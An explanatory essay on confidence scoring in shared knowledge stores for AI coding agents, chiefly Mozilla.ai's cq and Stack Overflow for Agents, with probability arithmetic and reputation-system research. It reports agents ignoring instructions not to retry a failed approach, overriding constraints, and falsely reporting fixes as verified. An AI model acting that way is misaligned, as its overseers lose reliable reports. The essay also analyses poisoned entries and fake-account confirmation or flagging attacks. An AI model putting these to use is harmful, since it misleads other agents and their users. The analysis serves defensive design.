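# Confirmations, flags and corrupted entries in knowledge shared by AI agents

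## What a count of confirmations can show

A shared store of agent knowledge is a collection of notes that many AI agents can search while they work and that some of them can add to. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model reads its instructions and writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. Software runs the command, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. A note, or entry, might describe a bug in a software library and a way around it. Many stores also collect ratings. Agents confirm entries they found correct in use and flag entries they found wrong, outdated or duplicated. Software turns the counts into a confidence score, which may decide which entries other agents see first.

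Developers want these stores because agents forget what they learn. Anthropic's engineers, in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, wrote that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before". An agent that spent an hour on an obscure fault on Monday may spend another hour on it on Tuesday, and so may every other agent that meets the same fault. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, called this the Ephemeral Intelligence Gap when it launched a store for agents. Wilson (2026) makes the same complaint in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* and adds that the repeated work uses electricity and cooling water. That paper is the proposal for Mozilla.ai's cq, a store in which confirmations raise an entry's score and flags lower it.

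There is some evidence that writing things down helps. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, recorded a project decision in one session and checked whether an agent in a later session would go against it. The later agent always did so without the record and never did with it, whether the model was strong or weak. The samples were small, with at most fifteen runs per condition. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, found that stored experience helped models of middling ability but lowered the performance of the strongest ones by several percentage points. It tested five models, with only one run each. The two results are probably compatible, because even a strong model can't deduce what a team decided last week, but it can often work out a bug fix for itself and may do worse when given someone else's notes.

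### How an entry reaches an agent

Retrieval is the step in which software picks entries relevant to a task and gives them to the agent. In Wilson's example, a developer asks an agent to add payments through Stripe. The agent sends the store a query with the tags "api", "payments" and "stripe" and the programming language in use. A server searches the agent's own notes, then its organisation's, then the public commons, runs safety checks on the results and returns a ranked list. The tags affect only the ranking, so an entry labelled for TypeScript can still reach an agent writing Python. The agent in the example receives an entry about sending Stripe too many requests. According to the entry, Stripe's reply has the status code for success, 200, with an error message inside, instead of the usual code 429. The entry ends with an instruction to look for an error field in every reply, which the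 agent adds to its plan before writing any code.

Once the entry is retrieved, the model generates its next command from that entry along with the user's request, the project's files and any other text in its context, and nothing in that process forces it to test the entry first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *MemDev-Bench*. They had a coding agent work through past tasks from real software projects while one of five memory systems recorded notes, then gave it a later task from the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, its success rate rose from 35.3% to as much as 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the rate fell from 94.0% to an average of 93.5% when the history included unrelated work.

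The losses are small on average, but their cause matters here. Chen and colleagues read failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory, and found 115 in which a stored note had visibly shaped the faulty decision. The agents tended to take the note as the solution without checking that it fitted, and some kept following it after the task had produced evidence against it. These notes came from the agent's own earlier work on the same project, and a note from a stranger's project is less likely to fit.

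Two other studies show that retrieved text can help or mislead agents, and that agents sometimes ignore it. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes a team of three agents doing web research with a shared memory. In one run, the memory helped an agent avoid dead ends that its teammates had already explored. In another, it biased an agent so strongly towards an answer that the agent overrode hard constraints in the question. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a system for automated machine-learning research tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times without success. Its instruction file stated that this failed and told it not to try again, but the model found reasons why this time was different.

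### Four ways an entry can be bad

Some entries are wrong from the start, for example when an agent misreads an error message or records a guess about a cause as fact. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that claims made up by a language model have the same form and stated confidence as real knowledge, and may cite invented sources. Reports from use help most against this kind of error, because each new task tests the claim again, provided the task would expose the fault.

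A stale entry was correct when its author wrote it. If Stripe changed its status codes tomorrow, Wilson's example would become false but keep all its confirmations, all of which were given honestly.

Other entries are correct only in some places. Wilson gives the example "Our Postgres needs 30s timeout, not default 5s", a fact about one company's database. An agent at another company that copies the setting may do harm. Some agents can honestly confirm an entry like this while others honestly flag it. An entry that works perfectly for half its readers and fails for the other half gets a middling score, which describes it poorly for everyone. Better matching of entries to tasks will not remove the problem. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, notes whose assumptions did not fit the new task caused the most failures when the history contained only related work.

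Finally, someone may plant a poisoned entry to mislead the agents that retrieve it. Wilson worries that a rich company could push "Always use our API" into the commons and treat any penalty as a marketing cost. Such advice may well work in the narrow sense that the agent's program runs, and honest agents will then confirm it.

### Why agreement is evidence at all

Suppose three agents each judge from their own use whether an entry is right, and each judges correctly 70% of the time. All three are correct with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single agent. With five agents the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%.

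This is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being correct, and that probability must exceed one half. The voters must also be correct independently of one another, so learning that one is right doesn't change the chances that the others are. If both conditions hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches certainty.

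Independence is the condition that fails most easily, and keeping votes secret does not guarantee it. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witness, so they tend to be right together if the witness is honest and wrong together if the witness lies. Agents have more in common than jurors do. They may read the same page of documentation or retrieve the same earlier entry, and, as Johnson notes, agents that run on the same underlying model make correlated judgements. In the extreme case where two of the three agents copy the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than the first agent alone.

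Shared evidence can even make a majority less reliable as more agents vote. Suppose a misleading documentation page lowers each agent's chance of judging correctly to 40%, and their errors are otherwise independent. The majority is then correct 35% of the time with three agents, but only about 25% with eleven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the central difficulty for jury theorems. Voters look independent only when we hold their common evidence fixed, but in some cases that evidence will mislead nearly everyone.

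A store also differs from a jury in that nobody has to vote. What it holds is a pile of confirmations, perhaps with a few flags, and the more useful calculation is how far each report should move an agent's belief. Say that 70% of entries in a store are right. Say also that an agent which tries a right entry confirms it 90% of the time, and an agent which tries a wrong one confirms it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an entry is right after one confirmation is

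(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875.

For three independent confirmations, the 0.9 and the 0.3 each enter three times:

(0.7 × 0.9³) / (0.7 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.3³) = 0.5103 / 0.5184 = 0.984.

The second and third agents' reports lower the chance that the entry is wrong from one in eight to one in 64 if those agents checked it independently. But if they only repeated what the first agent saw, their reports would have agreed with the first whether the entry was right or wrong, so the chance stays at one in eight.

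| Confirmations | Independent | Repeating one observation | Independent, but agents confirm wrong entries 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.875 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.875 | 0.769 |

The last column matters as much as the loss of independence. A confirmation is evidence only to the extent that agents confirm right entries more often than wrong ones. When agents confirm nearly everything, even three honest and independent reports barely change the probability that an entry is right. Wilson's Stripe entry shows how agents could confirm a wrong entry without being careless. It advises looking for an error field in every reply, which is harmless even if the entry's claim about status codes is false. An agent could follow that advice, finish its task and sincerely report that the entry worked.

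Wilson recognises the problem of repetition and suggests that three confirmations from three organisations might deserve more confidence than 800 from two. By the arithmetic above, if all the reports inside one organisation repeated a single observation, the 800 would count as two confirmations and give 0.955, compared with 0.984 for the three. Counting organisations only approximates counting observations, because three companies may run the same model and read the same documentation. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how badly a count misleads when many agents report from one source.

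### Turning counts into a score

Bayes' rule needs to know how often agents confirm wrong entries, and a store usually has no way to find out. A simpler rule needs only the counts:

score = (confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + flags + 2).

Jøsang and Ismail designed this rule for rating traders in online markets, in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). The name refers to the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The rule initially assumes that every rate of positive reports between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is equivalent to giving each new entry one imaginary confirmation and one imaginary flag. An entry with no reports therefore scores 0.5. One confirmation raises the score to 0.667, whereas a plain percentage would be 100%. Seven confirmations and one flag give 8/10, or 0.8.

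That 0.8 estimates how often future reports will be positive, not the probability that the entry is right. At the rates used above, and assuming that every agent that does not confirm an entry flags it, seven independent confirmations and one flag would put the probability that the entry is right at 0.999, because agents flag even a right entry one time in ten. The score can also be higher than the probability. In a store where agents confirm 80% of wrong entries, a wrong entry's score will settle at about 0.8.

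Jøsang and Ismail say that the reports must be independent, so that no feedback counts twice. They also propose a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of old reports each time a new one arrives. After a software update, for example, an entry with ten confirmations might receive three flags in a row. Without forgetting, it still scores 0.73. If each new report cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 30%, the score falls to 0.40. However, forgetting also takes away the benefit of a sound entry's long record.

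Neither version of the rule accounts for agents that used an entry and reported nothing. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) shows that such silence can hide dissatisfaction. The study covered 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins in 2002. Buyers left a comment in 68% of them, and 99% of those comments were positive. Dellarocas and Wood used the pattern of who commented, in what order, and who stayed silent to estimate that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied. They estimated that another 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied, and these buyers were the least likely to report it. Dellarocas and Wood argued that eBay should publish the number of silent transactions next to the ratings.

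Agents don't fear a bad rating in return, as traders on eBay did, but they may still leave failures unreported. A session may break off when a task fails, or the agent may never connect the failure with the entry it read forty steps earlier. Suppose 100 agents use an entry, which works for 60 and fails for 40. If half of the successes lead to a confirmation but only a tenth of the failures lead to a flag, the store will hold 30 confirmations and four flags. The Beta rule then gives 0.86 for an entry that works 60% of the time. If the store also recorded the 100 retrievals, it would at least show that 66 of the agents had reported nothing.

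All of this assumes that each report comes from a different party. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) gave that name to one party posing as many to gain control over a computer network that relies on having many separate members. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly equal computing resources and that everyone checks all identities at the same moment. Under the Beta rule, nine invented agents are enough to raise a new entry from 0.5 to 0.91.

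## Mozilla.ai's cq: a score that rises with confirmations and falls with flags

Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by the makers of the Firefox browser, released cq in March 2026. In its launch post, *cq*, the company wrote that knowledge in the store "earns trust through use, not authority". cq scores that trust with a rule even simpler than the Beta rule. Every entry starts at a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1, each flag subtracts 0.15, and the score stays between 0 and 1.

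Spark, a shared memory for coding agents that Tablan and colleagues described in 2025, already collected such reports. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a later study that ran experiments on Spark, explains that agents report whether an entry proved useful. Spark uses these reports to estimate how far an entry can be trusted, and ranks search results by that estimate and by relevance. When a new contribution restates something already in the store, Spark adds it to the older entry as supporting evidence. That is reasonable if the second agent discovered the fact for itself, but much less so if it had already read the older entry. Wilson regards Spark as the closest system to cq, but objects that a single company controls its store and that it has no identity checks and no process for promoting entries to a wider audience.

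### One entry, from proposal to flag

In the *Show HN* post that introduced cq on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one of its developers described a real entry. Software projects on GitHub can run automatic jobs from a file that lists ready-made components, called actions, with a version number for each. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often wrote version numbers several major releases out of date because its training data was old. The developer noticed this in a file and told the agent, which proposed an entry about the problem. Later, in an unrelated project, the developer used a different agent program with an OpenAI model. That agent queried cq before starting, found the entry, looked up the current versions on GitHub and used them. It then confirmed the entry. Under the published rule, a confirmation raises a new entry's score from 0.5 to 0.6.

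This is about as strong as a single confirmation can be, because the second agent ran on another company's model and checked the facts at their source. Both agents worked for the same developer, though, so the confirmation would not have raised a count of organisations. The store keeps almost none of this information. According to Mozilla.ai's *Schema*, the reference for cq's data formats, a request to confirm an entry contains only the entry's ID, so an agent that looked up the versions on GitHub sends the same request as one that merely found the advice sensible.

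An entry has three pieces of text. The summary describes what happened in at most 500 characters, the detail explains why it matters, and the action is an instruction to the next agent. An evidence block holds the score, the number of confirmations, and the dates of the first observation and the latest confirmation. Wilson's proposal has two further blocks. Provenance records who proposed the entry and who approved each promotion. Lifecycle records whether the entry is a permanent pitfall, a temporary workaround or a recommended tool, and when its score should start to fall. It also holds links to other entries, such as "contradicts" and "requires". Of these two blocks, version 0.3.1 of the published format keeps only a text field for the creator and a pointer to any entry that replaces this one, though a separate review record can name the person who approved the entry. The loss of the links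 is a pity, because a "requires" link would suit entries that are correct only under certain conditions.

cq finds entries mostly by their tags. It divides the number of tags that the query and the entry share by the number of different tags in the two together, then multiplies the result by 0.55. Matches on programming language, framework and general pattern add 0.15 each. If a Python agent searches for "api", "payments" and "stripe", a Python entry tagged "api", "payments" and "error-handling" shares two of the four different tags, so its relevance is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.425. The formula doesn't include confidence, so a disputed entry with the right tags can score as high as one that fifty agents have confirmed.

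An agent can flag an entry as "stale" if the behaviour it describes no longer exists, "incorrect" if the advice is wrong or makes things worse, or "duplicate" if another entry, which the agent must name, covers the same ground. If the entry about GitHub actions had recommended a particular version, for example, an agent could flag it as stale after the next major release. The agent may also write an explanation, but the server never shows that text to agents that query the store. This probably prevents anyone from using explanations to plant instructions, but it also means that a useful correction, such as "fixed in version 5", does not reach the next reader unless somebody proposes a new entry.

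The published constants include only one flag penalty, so an accurate entry flagged as a duplicate loses as much as an entry flagged as false. Duplicates may be common. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a store for internal teams at the software company SAP. By July 22, 2026, that store had processed 900 contributions, of which 417 produced no entry. Developers reviewed some of the 417 and found that almost all repeated existing knowledge. SAP's software filters contributions before they receive a score, whereas a duplicate flag in cq lowers an entry's score, which agents will read as doubt about its content.

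### What the number means to an agent

*cq Skill*, an instruction file that comes with the software, explains how agents should read the score. A score above 0.7 means that several agents have confirmed the entry. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the agent should treat the entry as a strong hint. Below 0.5, the entry may be outdated or in dispute, and the agent should check for flags. The file repeats that agents must verify an entry before relying on it, even when it scores above 0.7, because confidence is "a social signal, not a freshness guarantee".

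A new entry starts at the lower edge of the middle band, so advice that no second agent has tried already counts as a strong hint. Mozilla.ai's *Quickstart* guide shows this with a first entry about GitHub's GraphQL service, which the status display immediately places in the group from 0.5 to 0.7. The confirmation count also starts at one by default, presumably for the proposer's own observation, so an agent has to look for a count of two or more to know whether anyone else has checked the entry.

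The table compares cq's score with the Beta rule for the same reports.

| Reports, in order | cq | Beta rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 confirmations | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 confirmations, then 2 flags | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 confirmations | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 55 confirmations | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 55 confirmations, then 4 flags | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 flags, then 55 confirmations | 1.00 | 0.92 |

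Five confirmations raise an entry's score to the maximum, and the next fifty add nothing. Four flags then lower it to 0.4, as they would have without those fifty. The last two rows contain the same 59 reports in different orders, but cq scores one 0.4 and the other 1.0. The Beta rule without forgetting gives 0.92 for both.

The ceiling on the score helps when a software update makes a popular entry false, because the first four agents to notice can move the entry into the lowest band. Under the Beta rule, an entry with 55 confirmations would need 56 flags to fall below 0.5. The ceiling limits how much old confirmations can offset new flags, but an outdated entry that nobody flags stays at 1.0 indefinitely, since the published constants include no decay with time.

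The score also does not estimate how often an entry works. Unless the score reaches 0 or 1, six confirmations and four flags leave it unchanged, because the confirmations add 0.6 and the flags subtract 0.6. If more than 60% of reports are confirmations, the score tends to climb towards 1, and if fewer are, it tends to sink towards 0. For every ten reports, an entry with 70% confirmations gains 0.25 and one with 50% loses 0.25, until the score reaches a limit.

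The rule can therefore separate right entries from wrong ones if right entries get more than 60% confirmations and wrong ones get fewer. With the rates used earlier, where agents confirm 90% of right entries and 30% of wrong ones and flag the rest, a right entry gains 0.75 per ten reports and a wrong one loses 0.75. But if agents confirm 80% of wrong entries, a wrong entry gains 0.5 per ten reports and also ends up near the top. Unreported failures can inflate scores too. In the earlier example of an entry that worked for 60 of 100 agents, the store received 30 confirmations and four flags, so 88% of the reports were positive, well above the 60% threshold.

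Some instructions in *cq Skill* make agents more likely to confirm entries on little evidence. An agent should confirm an entry as soon as the advice resolves an issue or helps it avoid a potential mistake, without waiting for the task to finish. But an agent that follows a warning doesn't find out whether ignoring it would have caused a problem. In one worked example, an entry warns that two settings for the Rust programming language conflict when GitHub runs a project's tests. The agent configures the project with only one of the settings and then confirms the entry, though it would have seen no conflict even if the warning were false. The file's Stripe example is stricter because the agent confirms only after verifying how the service behaves.

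To test the calibration of cq's scores, and so whether a score of 0.8 deserves the trust that agents place in it, somebody would have to collect entries with that score, test them, and count how many were right. The SAP team lists calibrating its own heuristic trust score as ongoing work. Mozilla.ai publishes cq's constants without a derivation and distributes them in a software package, *cq-schema*, so that other implementations can compute the same scores. Any error in the constants would affect everyone who uses the package.

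### The price of pushing an entry up or down

An attacker who controls several accounts can promote a false entry with only a few confirmations. Three raise its score from 0.5 to 0.8, which is in the top band, and five raise it to 1.0. Three confirmations also give 0.8 under the Beta rule, so cq is no easier to manipulate in this range. But the Beta score keeps rising with further confirmations, so an entry with hundreds of honest confirmations scores higher than one with five false ones, whereas in cq both score 1.0. An agent could still compare the confirmation counts, but the bands it is told to use depend only on the score.

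Suppressing a good entry takes even less effort. One flag lowers a new entry's score to 0.35, in the lowest band, and two flags cancel three confirmations. Four flags discredit an entry no matter how many confirmations it has, and the attacker can then keep the score from recovering by adding two flags for every three new honest confirmations. Someone promoting a false entry needs three confirmations to offset every two honest flags.

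One argument for setting the penalties this way round is that bad advice can break a working system, while an agent that lacks a good entry usually only spends longer on the problem. A low score also doesn't delete an entry; it only prompts the agent to check for flags. But a company whose product has a well-known fault would gain from discrediting the entry that describes it, and could do this with less effort by flagging the entry than by posting false advice. An agent that checked the flags would find four reports of "incorrect" with no explanations, just as it would if the entry really were wrong.

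The damage from either attack depends on whether agents verify what they read. An agent that follows the instruction to verify would catch many false entries, whatever their scores. But in Chen and colleagues' failed runs, agents took stored notes as the solution without checking them, which suggests that a written instruction won't always be enough.

### What Mozilla.ai proposed and what it has built

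Wilson proposed using the score alongside counts of organisations, reputations, automatic detection of suspicious contributors and human approval. His proposal has three tiers, which he calls local (the agent's own notes), remote (its organisation's store) and global (the public commons). A person must approve an entry before it enters the remote or global tier.

Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* guide adds one more protection. The store would record the model family of each confirming agent and show the breakdown to any agent reading the entry. This would help where several organisations run the same model.

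| Protection in the design | State of the published system |
| --- | --- |
| Count of distinct organisations behind an entry | No such field in the format |
| Model family of each confirming agent | A confirmation request contains only the entry's ID |
| Loss of confidence after 90 days without a new confirmation | The format stores the date of the last confirmation, but the constants include no decay |
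| Reputation for contributors, detection of unusual volumes | Still design material in March 2026 |
| Human review at each promotion | Works for the shared remote store; no route yet for outsiders to nominate entries to the commons |

An outside review of the project from March 2026, also titled *cq*, found that the software did less than the proposal described. The review listed the global commons, the identity layer, the automatic content filters and the richer trust model as plans. The working parts were a local store, an optional team store, a dashboard for reviewers and the server that connects them.

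The commons has since opened for reading. By May 2026, Mozilla.ai was running a hosted service, and the company said in its announcement, *cq exchange*, that its own staff were filling the commons with a first set of entries and nobody else could add or nominate one. Mozilla.ai's undated documentation for version 0.16.0 of the *Go SDK*, a toolkit for connecting other programs to cq, likewise describes the open commons as "not yet available". On this evidence, the scoring rule has not yet been tested on entries from strangers, where false accounts would matter most. For now, the risk lies mainly inside an organisation's own store, from a careless colleague or a compromised agent.

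Wilson's 90-day rule would cover some cases that the ceiling does not. An entry that nobody had confirmed for three months would begin to lose confidence even if nobody flagged it. But a single confirmation restarts the 90 days, and the design does not require a fresh check before confirming. An agent that followed harmless but outdated advice could confirm it and delay the loss of confidence for another three months.

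Promoting an entry to the commons raises a different problem, because company names and internal details must be removed first, and this changes the text. Wilson imagines a financial company whose agents learn that an internal risk-scoring service needs a timeout of 15 seconds during batch processing, instead of the documented five. Twelve agents across four teams confirm this. An agent then rewrites the entry as general advice that internal services doing batch work may need three times the documented timeout, and a reviewer approves it. The twelve confirmations support the original claim about one service, but they are hardly evidence for the general claim, which nobody has tested on a second service. If the entry keeps its confirmation count in the commons, agents elsewhere will take the count as support for the general claim.

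A second example in the proposal avoids this. Three organisations separately nominate entries about payment notifications. One found that Stripe resends a notification after a timeout, another saw the same notification arrive three times during an outage, and the third advises storing each event's ID and checking for duplicates. A reviewer combines the entries into a single rule, that software receiving such notifications must recognise repeats. Three separately written entries are better evidence than three confirmations of one text, because an agent can confirm a text merely by agreeing with it. However, the three organisations could still have learned the fact from the same documentation page.

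### What a reviewer can and cannot catch

Human review is the main protection today for entries that leave one developer's machine. According to the project's README, *cq*, the software automatically copies locally proposed entries to the remote store, and other agents can use them once a person approves them there. Wilson writes that reviewers judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but do not verify the observation behind it, because "No reviewer can reproduce the agent's runtime conditions." He considers this a pragmatic choice and compares it to the standard for human contributions on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia.

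The comparison is a little too favorable, because claims that a language model made up look just like real ones, as Johnson noted, so judging by appearance works less well on text from agents. Review should still catch a company secret, an advertisement or an instruction to switch off a security check, since these are visible in the text. It will be much less effective against a wrong status code. A reviewer for a company's own store may at least know the system in question, which a reviewer for a worldwide commons usually would not.

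Wilson also worries about volume. He suggests batches of two or three entries at natural pauses in a person's work, and a system in which contributors gradually earn privileges, including the right to review. Reviewers would lose standing if agents often flagged entries they had approved. This would give reviewers a reason to be careful, but someone who used false flags to suppress good entries would also harm the standing of the reviewers who had approved them.

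A developer can share what an agent learned just by glancing at the proposed entries and clicking a button. In *First Line of Defense for cq*, Mozilla.ai acknowledged that this speed encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated decision over one's own judgement. The company was mainly concerned about leaks, since an agent's notes on a session can include passwords, personal information or details of a private network.

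The company responded with the VIBE check, developed by Lauren Mushro, a design lead for responsible AI at the Bank of Montreal. It covers vulnerabilities, the gap between intention and impact, biases and blind spots, and edge cases. The post illustrates the second item with an agent that fixes a memory leak by removing a loop that looks redundant. The program gets faster, but the loop also contained an old check on incoming data, and without it an attacker can inject commands into the database. An entry recommending the fix would pass any test that checked only for the memory leak.

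In cq, the agent runs the check on its own draft before proposing it. Under the rules in *cq Skill*, passwords, personal data, identifiers of private systems and advice that mainly weakens security count as hard findings. If the agent finds any of these, it must write a cleaned version, and the user chooses the original, chooses the cleaned version or drops the entry. If cleaning leaves nothing coherent, the agent must not propose the entry. Milder problems, such as a general rule drawn from a single observation, are soft concerns. The agent mentions them to the user and can then go ahead.

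This procedure doesn't fully follow the framework it comes from. According to Mozilla.ai's post, developers should not hand the vulnerability part to an agent, and intention versus impact also needs close human oversight. Yet the agent does the first assessment of all four parts, and the person mostly sees its conclusions. Someone who tends to trust the agent's draft may well trust its assessment of that draft too. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that a checklist can't remove automation bias, that developers with a deadline may approve entries without reading them closely, and that the check does not replace automatic filters on the server.

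The check also does little to test whether an entry is true. A false claim about an API would raise at most a soft concern if it were tidy and harmless. The check runs only when an agent proposes an entry, and the confirmations and flags that later change the score get no such review.

### Why money does not settle it

Some related systems make contributors stake money on what they submit, and they lose some or all of it if an entry turns out to be bad. Wilson accepts that this encourages people to be careful, but says a rich company could write off the losses, a risk he calls "pay to pollute".

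Requiring a larger deposit would not easily solve the problem. Suppose a planted entry would bring a company $50,000 in extra business, with a one in four chance of losing the deposit. The deposit would have to exceed $200,000 for the company to expect a loss. A developer who wants to share a bug fix earns nothing from it and would never risk that much, since a few mistaken flags might forfeit the whole sum. A deposit small enough for the developer would be too small to deter the company. Someone would also have to decide which entries are bad, and agents have no reason to flag self-serving advice that works.

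Wilson would therefore give stakes less weight than independent confirmations and human review, and the *Architecture* guide uses the same order. He also suggests watching for anyone who contributes an unusual share of the entries in one field, and making new claims expensive but confirmations cheap. That pricing would discourage a flood of new entries but also make false confirmations cheaper. Unless cq can establish that confirmations come from separate parties, a company that can afford to lose its deposit could also pay for the five accounts needed to raise its entry to 1.0.

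## Stack Overflow: votes by people, then by agents

In cq, readers cannot tell from a high score whether five confirmations came from five parties or from one. Stack Overflow tries to solve this problem by linking every agent to a person. Its shared store, Stack Overflow for Agents, entered public beta on June 10, 2026, according to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). Each agent's owner must have a Stack Overflow account, and the agent's posts, votes and verifications affect the owner's reputation.

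The beta started with three kinds of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem, what the agent tried and what still blocks it. A TIL ("today I learned") covers one bug: what broke, what the agent tried, what fixed it and why. A Blueprint describes a design that other agents can reuse, its tradeoffs and when it fails. Stack Overflow sets the highest standard for Blueprints, because a bad one could mislead every agent that builds the same kind of system.

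Agents are supposed to search before they start a task or when they get stuck. For example, if a program loses its database connection after an update, an agent might find a TIL that recommends a 30-second timeout. The agent applies the fix and reports whether it worked as written, worked with changes, or did not work. The service gives these reports more weight than votes, according to goncalovelosa's blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026). If the search finds nothing and the agent solves the problem alone, it drafts a post and shows it to its owner.

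The middle outcome improves on cq. An agent that got the fix to work with a timeout of ten seconds can report that change to the next reader. In cq, the same agent could only confirm or flag the entry, and neither would pass on the correction.

What happens before a post appears is less clear. Stack Overflow says that humans approve posts, but the only mechanism it describes is a file with an instruction for the agent to show its owner the draft. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that agents have no direct write access. Tech Times uses "multi-agent verification loop" for an automated check of the code's correctness before a human moderator sees the post, while Stack Overflow uses the phrase for the reports that agents send in afterwards. Whether approval is enforced or only requested matters because agents sometimes ignore instructions, as the machine-learning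 system that kept trying 100 epochs did.

### Paying for verification

Agents earn reputation for verifying posts but not for writing them. This could reduce the kind of silence that Dellarocas and Wood found among dissatisfied buyers on eBay. If a report of failure earns as much as a report of success, owners have a reason to let their agents submit both.

The same reward is available to an agent that never runs the fix. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, warn that agents in online marketplaces for software work can learn to optimise against whatever procedure evaluates them. An obvious way to catch a lazy verifier is to compare its reports with everyone else's, but this can backfire. Take the rates used earlier, where 70% of entries are right and honest agents confirm 90% of right entries and 30% of wrong ones. Two honest agents that test the same entry will agree about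 75% of the time. Now suppose a third agent tests nothing and repeats the majority verdict on entries that already have many reports. It will say yes to right entries and no to wrong ones, so it agrees with a randomly chosen honest report with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

An agent that copies earlier reports adds no information, yet it looks more reliable than the agents that did the work. A store could prevent copying by hiding earlier reports until an agent has submitted its own, but agents need to see those reports to decide whether to use a fix.

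### The first six months

Stack Overflow's existing users disliked the idea. In June the announcement on Meta, the forum where they discuss the site, stood at minus 48 votes, and goncalovelosa counted twelve answers, all critical. In the most popular answer, a user asked how the company would make money from readers that do not look at advertisements. Another user pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service banned AI agents from using its platform. Others objected that posts on the new service lack the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and reuse the older site's content. None of the complaints in goncalovelosa's account describes a planted or false post.

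The licence could also affect reliability, because errors in the agents' posts will be harder to study if the company restricts copying. Most of what researchers know about errors on the older site comes from studies of its freely available posts.

People later registered new agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a plugin for ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026). The report gives no starting figure, so the service could still be small. By December it had a fourth kind of post, the playbook. Agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers, according to the show notes to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, an interview with Stack Overflow's vice-president of product. A question on the older site often has several competing answers for a reader to compare,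 but a TIL presents one agent's fix and explanation, and any disagreement has to come from later replies and reports.

Meanwhile the older site has nearly stopped growing. A Russian news report, CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026), gives a figure of 808 new questions in October 2026, down from more than 207,000 a month at the peak in early 2014. In a post quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company replied that people still visit to check AI-written answers. But with so few new questions, newcomers have little chance to earn the human reputation that the agents' service relies on. Many who already have it are the long-standing users who were hostile on Meta, and they may be the least willing to register an agent.

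### What a named owner adds

Douceur's proof that one party can always pose as many parties applies to networks without a central authority to vouch for identities. Stack Overflow is the authority here, so an attacker who wants to pose as a hundred parties needs a hundred accounts, and the company can look for accounts that behave alike. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, Alex Lato described the link between agent and owner as more or less permanent. This makes penalties more useful, because an agent that remembers nothing between sessions won't behave better after losing reputation, but its owner might.

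The protection depends on how much the owner has to lose. Lato also said that opening an account is very quick. A penalty would hurt someone with fifteen years of answers, but a new user could abandon the account and open another. The sample profile in Stack Overflow's announcement shows an agent called JonnyFive, whose owner has a reputation of 101, about what ten upvotes earn on the older site. That owner is the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, so it is clear who is responsible, but an unknown owner with 101 points would offer much less assurance.

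One owner can also have many agents, and Lato said she had a dozen on the service. If all twelve verified the same post from the same project, they might be repeating one observation. The store records who owns each agent, so it could count owners instead of agents. But separate owners, like separate organisations in cq, may run the same model.

A named owner also does not prove that the agent ran the fix. goncalovelosa points out that agents can report successes that never happened, whereas the companies that build coding agents can see automated test results. An owner with a dozen agents will probably not read every report before it goes out. Stack Overflow would know whom to hold responsible for a false report, but only after someone discovered that it was false.

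### What people's votes measured

On the older Stack Overflow site, a large community with named accounts and reputations rated technical advice. For *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Mengsu Chen, Felix Fischer and colleagues collected answers containing code for security tasks, such as encrypting data or connecting safely to a server. They sorted similar pieces of code into 953 groups and judged whether each was secure, which gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

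| Average | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score (upvotes minus downvotes) | 5 | 14 |
| Views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Duplicates of the code | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Insecure answers had higher scores on average, so a developer who chose answers by score would have tended towards insecure code. Part of the gap may come from exposure, since the insecure answers had about twice as many views. But dividing the average score by the average views still gives 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. A few very popular answers could account for much of this difference, so the figures show that voting did not give insecure answers lower average scores, but not that voters prefer insecure code.

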